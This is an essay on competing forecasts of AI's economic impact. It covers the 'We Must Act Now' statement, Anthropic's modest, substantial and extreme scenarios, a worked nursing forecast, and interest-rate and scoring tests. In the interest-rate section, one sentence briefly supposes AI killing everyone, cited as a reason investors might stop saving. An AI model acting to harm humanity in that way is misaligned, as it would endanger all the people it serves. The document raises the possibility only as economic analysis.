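In December 2025, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published a collection of essays by both economists, such as David Autor and Joseph Stiglitz, and technologists, such as Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt. AI companies have also been hiring economists. OpenAI and Anthropic both have chief economists, and Imas now works at Google DeepMind.

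The three workshop organisers then joined Cunningham to write "We Must Act Now", a statement released in July 2026. They warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build institutions that "steer" AI towards complementing people.

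The statement went from about 200 signatories to nearly 2,000 within days. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes this broad agreement to the statement's short, vague wording. Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who disagree about a great deal, both signed. So did OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, according to Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action*.

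The statement contains no probabilities or growth rates, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. Acemoglu signed it a month after repeating his forecast of a 0.55% productivity gain over a decade. Korinek, whose full-automation scenario with Suh has growth of 18% a year, helped organise it.

Some people who refused to sign the AI open letter expect a lot from AI. Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, explains his decision in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He would change the "may" in "may become radically more powerful" to "is likely to", though he doubts AI will transform the economy by 2030. He objects mainly to the word "steer", because he thinks governments should respond to problems as they appear instead of trying to direct a technology whose effects nobody knows yet.

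The economics blogger Noah Smith gives similar reasons in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He feared that his signature would look like support for policies the organisers had not yet named. He also suspects that Acemoglu, who has said he helped revise the text, was responsible for the part about steering. Smith doubts that anyone can steer AI in this way, because inventors rarely know whether their inventions will replace workers or help them. He notes that employment rates for Americans in their early twenties and for those aged 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT.

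John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution was blunter. He was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu, explaining why he had signed, wrote that the pursuit of AGI amounts to a plan to push people out of meaningful work, so redirecting AI has to come first. The two disagree about the role of government, and neither position depends on a growth forecast.

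Press coverage presented the statement as an admission of ignorance. In Lichtenberg's headline, hundreds of economists admit that "they're flying blind on AI", although the statement contains no such admission. The line about driving in fog comes from one organiser's comment in the press release. Lichtenberg attributes it to Korinek, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) attributes it to Cunningham.

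### Changes in tone and in forecasts

Economists' tone has changed. Casselman found that most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market but had begun to take the possibility seriously. Daniel Rock, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that AI had not yet hit the labour market, "but I think it's coming". Brynjolfsson said the productivity gains would not take decades this time.

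The technology itself seems to have changed some economists' minds more than conversations with technologists did. Imas was fairly sceptical when ChatGPT came out. He told Casselman that he changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem step by step, and began to think AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. He and Moll share a baseline of 4 to 5% growth, well above the usual 2%, so his change of mind probably affected his forecast as well as his tone.

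Lichtenberg reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption, yet Acemoglu's productivity forecast is slightly lower than the one he published in 2025. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's February panel raised its odds of rapid AI progress but barely changed its economic forecasts.

Nobody has tracked the same group of economists from before the workshops and company jobs until now, so we can't measure the effect of contact alone. Contact has clearly changed what some of them study, but there is little sign so far that it has raised the typical growth forecast. The July statement isn't evidence either way, because signers didn't have to give a forecast.

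Economists are now also seeing what AI can do in their own work. *Robot economists' rise* (Irwin and Brown, October 2026) reported that AI had become "shockingly good" at much of the work economists produce. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, had just used it to build a website of economic data and analysis. He said that every conversation with his colleagues was a mixture of "excitement, angst and confusion".

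This should matter to economists who doubted abilities they had not seen, but it gives much less reason to change a forecast that is low because hospitals and builders are slow to adopt new technology.

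## What a forecast both sides could use would contain

The economists and technologists who signed "We Must Act Now" could agree on a text because it contained no numbers. To find out who is right, they would need forecasts that state the same things. Amodei gives a growth rate but not the adoption it depends on, Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023, and Korinek and his co-authors at Anthropic don't say how likely their scenarios are.

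A joint forecast would need eight entries. The table below fills them in for nursing in American hospitals, using hypothetical numbers. The nursing example comes from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to those scenarios, which uses a nurse's day to explain how AI changes a job. AI may chart vital signs or order ward supplies, but it can't bathe patients.

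| Entry | What forecasters need to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What AI can do, at what cost and error rate | Charts vital signs and drafts discharge instructions with no more errors than nurses, at a tenth of the cost |
| Tasks | A fixed list, its share of working time and the time AI saves | Paperwork, ordering and scheduling, 30% of nursing hours in 2025; AI halves the time, including checks |
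| Adoption | Share of that work done with AI, by year | 10% in 2026, 50% in 2029 |
| σ | How easily these tasks make up for others | 0, because every patient needs a fixed amount of paperwork and bedside care |
| Research | How much AI speeds up further improvements | No effect before 2030 |
| Outcome | What to measure, and where | Patients treated per nursing hour in American hospitals, adjusted for how ill they are |
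| Date | When to measure it | 2029, compared with 2025 |
| Probability | Chance of the capability, and of the outcome with and without it | 80% for the capability; 60% for a rise of at least 5% with it, 5% without it |

These entries imply a gain of about 8%:

hours saved = 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 7.5%

patients per hour = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.075) = 1.08 times as many

The overall chance of a rise of at least 5% is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 49%.

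Suppose an economist expects only 20% adoption because hospitals kept paper records for so long, while a technologist expects 90%. With the other entries unchanged, the economist forecasts a gain of 3% and the technologist a gain of 16%. They disagree only about adoption by hospitals, so another test of what AI can do wouldn't resolve their disagreement. If AI did all the paperwork instantly in every hospital, the gain would still be only 43%. Anyone who forecasts a larger gain has to include tasks such as bathing patients, and so has to forecast what robots will be able to do.

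The task list needs a base year because the tasks people do keep changing. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in a 2024 draft of their research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800. A forecast that AI will do "80% of human tasks" could therefore come true without much change in how many people work.

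### The Anthropic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues come closest to providing everything on the list. Their three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates and differ in what happens by the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
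| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, because its inputs are all high and they multiply. By Hulten's formula, AI raises TFP by a total of about 3% in the substantial scenario and 14% in the extreme one. The first three inputs are the tasks affected, the use of AI in them and the gain from using it. Raising any one of these from its substantial value to its extreme value, with the other inputs unchanged, lifts the total only to between 5 and 6%.

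TFP growth accounts for 7.3 percentage points of the 15.4% growth rate, and additional capital accounts for the rest. When AI takes over a task completely, firms need more computers to do it, and the economy's capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. The effect on GDP therefore depends on how readily people supply that capital. In the main version of the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. It is only 21% higher if the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, and 43% higher if firms can get as much capital as they want at the usual price.

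The 15.4% is growth in a single year. Growth averages about 10% a year from mid-2026, and roughly half of the scenario's total productivity gain comes in the final twelve months. If this happened, MacAskill's side would win its bet against Moll almost four years before the deadline at the end of 2033.

The scenarios meet the list's requirements well for tasks, adoption, outcomes and dates, but less well for capability, because they give the share of tasks AI can affect without an error rate or a price. They cover only cognitive work and leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. All three use σ = 0.5, although Charles Jones, a co-author, has used 0.3 and 0.2 in his work with Tonetti.

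Research is the weakest entry. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The model accounts for self-improving AI through assumed productivity gains, whereas *GATE* (2025) derives automation from spending on computing and better algorithms. Korinek and colleagues say their model can't produce an explosion driven by research and that its estimate of AI's effects on innovation is probably a lower bound. The model therefore omits the main argument of technologists who expect such an explosion.

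According to Anthropic, the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed in familiar ways. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults about several of the entries. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of the work it can do, and each suitable task to take about a third less time. In the model, the median outcome across respondents is GDP 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, or average growth of about 3.4% a year from 2024 to 2030. But when Karger and his co-authors asked the public directly about growth in 2025–2029, the median answer was 2.4%.

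The surveys reached different people, only 3,259 of the Americans answered every question required for the model, and the remaining entries came from the model itself. Still, the gap suggests that people's beliefs about AI and its use may imply faster growth than they forecast when asked for a single number. Filling in all the entries would at least make them notice the difference.

### Capability ratings and a research agenda

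The OECD has concentrated on the first entry. In 2025 it published trial versions of nine indicators that compare AI with human abilities, including language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity and manipulation. Each indicator has five levels, and the top level is full human equivalence. More than 50 experts helped develop the indicators over five years, and they rated current AI at level 2 or 3 on every one.

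To reach a level, AI has to perform its tasks accurately and consistently, so the ratings account for reliability in a way that a 50% time horizon doesn't. They also cover social and physical skills that software tests leave out. But they don't include costs, and the steps between levels may not be equally hard, so the ratings are difficult to extrapolate. They also went out of date quickly. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledged that they needed revising for the systems of 2025 and promised an update in early 2026.

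A follow-up OECD paper (2026) compares the ratings with what each occupation requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the paper introduces an "AI Capability Gap Index" for this comparison. Some occupations are most exposed to AI that handles language and reasoning, others to robotics and machine vision. The index could supply the task list for a joint forecast. The OECD itself says the effects also depend on adoption, regulation and how firms reorganise, so the forecast's other entries would have to come from elsewhere.

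*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "grand challenges" for economists, including growth, innovation, income distribution, the concentration of power, safety and the transition to transformative AI. Because it is a list of research topics, it contains no forecast to check.

The 2024 draft is more useful for forecasters because it proposes specific things to measure. These include the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers in each type of job, and between the products that consumers buy. Jones and Tonetti had to infer σ from older studies of capital and labour in general, so direct estimates would help settle one of the largest disagreements in the economic models. The draft also recommends tracking energy use, the creation of new industries and long-term interest rates.

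### Observations that would separate the positions

Anton Shenk proposed three questions in AI Frontiers in May 2026: which jobs AI can automate, whether the economy can absorb what AI companies produce, and whether AI can automate innovation. For each he suggested data to watch, much of which governments already collect. He judged that sceptics were "winning on points" at the time, but noted that forecasters of explosive growth were not making claims about 2026.

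The share of work that firms give to AI is the earliest of these signals. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and did about 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. Their scenarios then follow S-shaped curves, which readers can use to calculate the shares at later dates.

| Share of all work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
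| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

By 2028 the extreme share is more than three times the modest one, so a decent survey could tell them apart. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capability, adoption and productivity are moving, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). A recession or another economic shock could hide the early signs.

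Today's 1.4% is only a rough estimate, though it appears to support the small forecasts. The Census Bureau found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure for use within tasks because most firms use it for only some of their work. Karger and his co-authors had estimated that about 3% of American working hours in 2024 were AI-assisted. By that measure, the modest scenario's 4% in 2030 would be only slightly above the 2024 level. Neither figure measures how much of the use is profitable, which Acemoglu's formula requires.

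Shenk also wants to know whether adoption is spreading into regulated industries such as health care. In May he cited census data showing that in most industries, fewer than 10% of firms used AI. That supports forecasters who expect slow adoption, though a single reading can't show whether adoption is speeding up.

For jobs, he suggests watching wages. If copywriters earn less while nurses and tradespeople remain valuable, he would see that as a sign that Acemoglu is right about AI's limits. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, he would think AI is learning the harder tasks, as Korinek expects.

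This test has a serious flaw, because lower pay for copywriters and higher pay for electricians would be consistent with both almost no effect on growth and growth of 15%. In Korinek's own extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. That pay could rise if, for example, faster design and permitting led to more building projects and a shortage of construction workers.

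The number of people affected is a better test. Copywriters are about 0.17% of the American workforce, so even a collapse in their wages would be weak evidence about the wider economy. Cognitive employment falls by 0.5% by 2030 in the modest scenario and by 21.5% in the extreme one. So far the effects on the labour market have been small, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge, and Shenk found no narrowing of wage gaps. These findings favour the forecasts of small change, though they are also consistent with the start of a much larger one.

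Prices in bottleneck industries could help show whether Jones and Tonetti's slow future or Bayesian Investor's forecast of capable robots by 2030 is closer to right. Care and building work should become more expensive relative to software if people remain the bottleneck, and eventually cheaper if robots take over that work. Forecasters would have to agree on the industries beforehand, because the same job can be classified in different ways. Anthropic's web page presents nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into, but the technical report puts it in the cognitive group that AI affects.

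On research, Shenk looks for more patents per dollar spent, shorter times from the start of a project to its first patent, and more successful clinical trials. He found no improvement. Patents could become misleading because AI can help firms write more applications, just as it helps programmers submit more code. Trial results are harder to inflate, but they take years. His best test is whether research output starts to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers.

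That may happen first at AI companies. METR's October assessment of Anthropic is some evidence for the research loop within AI, but Shenk's readings give no sign of a similar acceleration in science as a whole.

Productivity statistics will probably be the last evidence to separate the scenarios. The scenarios' assumptions imply total TFP gains of about 0.4%, 0.9% and 2.7% by the start of 2028, and the first two would be very hard to tell apart in national data. Bank of America's May estimate of a 0.1% effect on output counts against anyone who expected a boom by now, but it can't distinguish between scenarios that hardly diverge before 2028.

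### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets might give an earlier signal, because investors can gain or lose money on what happens over the next ten or thirty years. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Firms that expect a boom also want to borrow to build factories and data centres. With fewer savers and more borrowers, lenders can charge more. The standard formula is

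real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption per person

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists often use values between 1 and 2. With γ at 1, a certain rise in growth from 2 to 15% a year would add 13 percentage points to the interest rate.

Investors are not certain, though, and small probabilities have little effect. Suppose they think growth over the next ten years will be either 2 or 15% a year, and give the higher rate a probability p. With γ at 1, the formula becomes

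rise in the ten-year rate ≈ −ln(1 − p + p × e^(−1.3)) ÷ 10

| Chance of 15% growth for ten years | Rise in the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 0.8 points |
| 25% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 4.5 points |

At the end of 2025, ten-year American government bonds that protect investors against inflation paid about 1.9% a year, roughly what they had paid in the mid-2000s. The rate had been about −1% in 2021, but most of the rise came in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Investors as a group therefore didn't seem to expect a decade of explosive growth, though they could have seen a modest chance of one. For example, if the rate would have been 1% without AI, the remaining 0.9 points would be consistent with a 12% chance.

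Rates are even less informative about a short or late burst of growth. Moll and MacAskill's bet breaks even at a 20% chance of a single year of 15% growth by the end of 2033, and that chance would raise the ten-year rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The inference can fail in several other ways. Investors may be wrong, or may not have thought about AI. Those who expect explosive growth can bet on rising rates, but they have limited capital, and the bet pays off when they already expect to be rich. High rates might also reflect government borrowing. Chow and his co-authors point out that fear of extinction would raise rates too, because people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save.

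The distribution of the gains also matters. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI, because nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. People who live on their wages might save more if they expected this, which would push interest rates down. The return on capital in the scenario rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, but the model has no link between growth and the return that savers demand. Korinek and colleagues plan to add one and say it could raise the return substantially.

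### Keeping score

Two groups could fill in the same forecast every year and still learn little if nobody scored the results. Lee (2026), in the machine-learning conference paper *Position*, argues that predicting AI's effects on work should be a central problem for machine-learning researchers as well as economists. Machine-learning researchers have long studied what happens when a system trained on old data is used in new conditions. Each new generation of AI can do different tasks, so the relationships that economists measured with earlier models may no longer hold.

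Lee proposes competitions in which labour-market specialists choose the outcomes, such as employment in particular occupations, and teams from any field try to predict them. The organisers would score the forecasts repeatedly with a measure such as the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a technologist gives the nursing forecast 80%, an economist gives it 20%, and it comes true, the technologist scores 0.04 and the economist scores 0.64. One result could be luck, but a consistent difference across yearly forecasts for forty occupations would be much harder to dismiss.

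Lee considers two objections. The first is that markets will adjust without forecasts. Lee replies that firms and workers need forecasts to decide whether to invest or retrain. The second objection is that economists already have suitable methods. Lee wants to combine the methods of both fields, and admits that machine learning also depends on past data.

Lee is also interested in using language models as simulated workers and firms. One team simulated 8.4 million people in New York and compared their collective behaviour with official statistics. Researchers can use a simulation like this to explore conditions that no economy has experienced, but a good match with today's labour market doesn't show that the simulated people would behave realistically after losing their jobs to AI. Lee recommends the technique mainly for generating and testing ideas.

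In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, review forecasts of when AGI will arrive. They had language models write most of the first draft. They conclude that the field can't yet check its methods against outcomes, because AGI hasn't arrived. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and outsiders rarely check influential models.

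Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on observations that would make them reconsider their plans. One example is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help. In METR's tests, the best models can already do tasks of about a working week, and the length of task they can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months, so they could pass this threshold within half a year. The tasks they can complete in real work are much shorter, so governments would need to specify which kind of project counts. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, a standard that Anthropic's scenarios don't meet.

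### Disagreements that would remain

Shared definitions would remove some disputes, but Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions. A scoring system could help with forecasts of next year's adoption or wages, but it can't provide a track record for an economy in which machines do nearly everything, because no such economy has existed. For that part of the forecast, people will still rely heavily on their starting beliefs.

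Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a government expects AI to spread slowly through hospitals and responds by reforming its licensing rules, adoption may speed up and make the original forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts that compare the results of different policies. A forecast of a 20% chance of explosive growth is of limited use to a minister who doesn't know which decisions would raise or lower that chance.

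Better forecasts also can't settle what people should value. GDP omits much of what they care about, including most of their free time, and a joint forecast would still have to pick which outcomes to measure. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, transferring about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers would keep their income where it would be without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Two people could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether to make the transfer.
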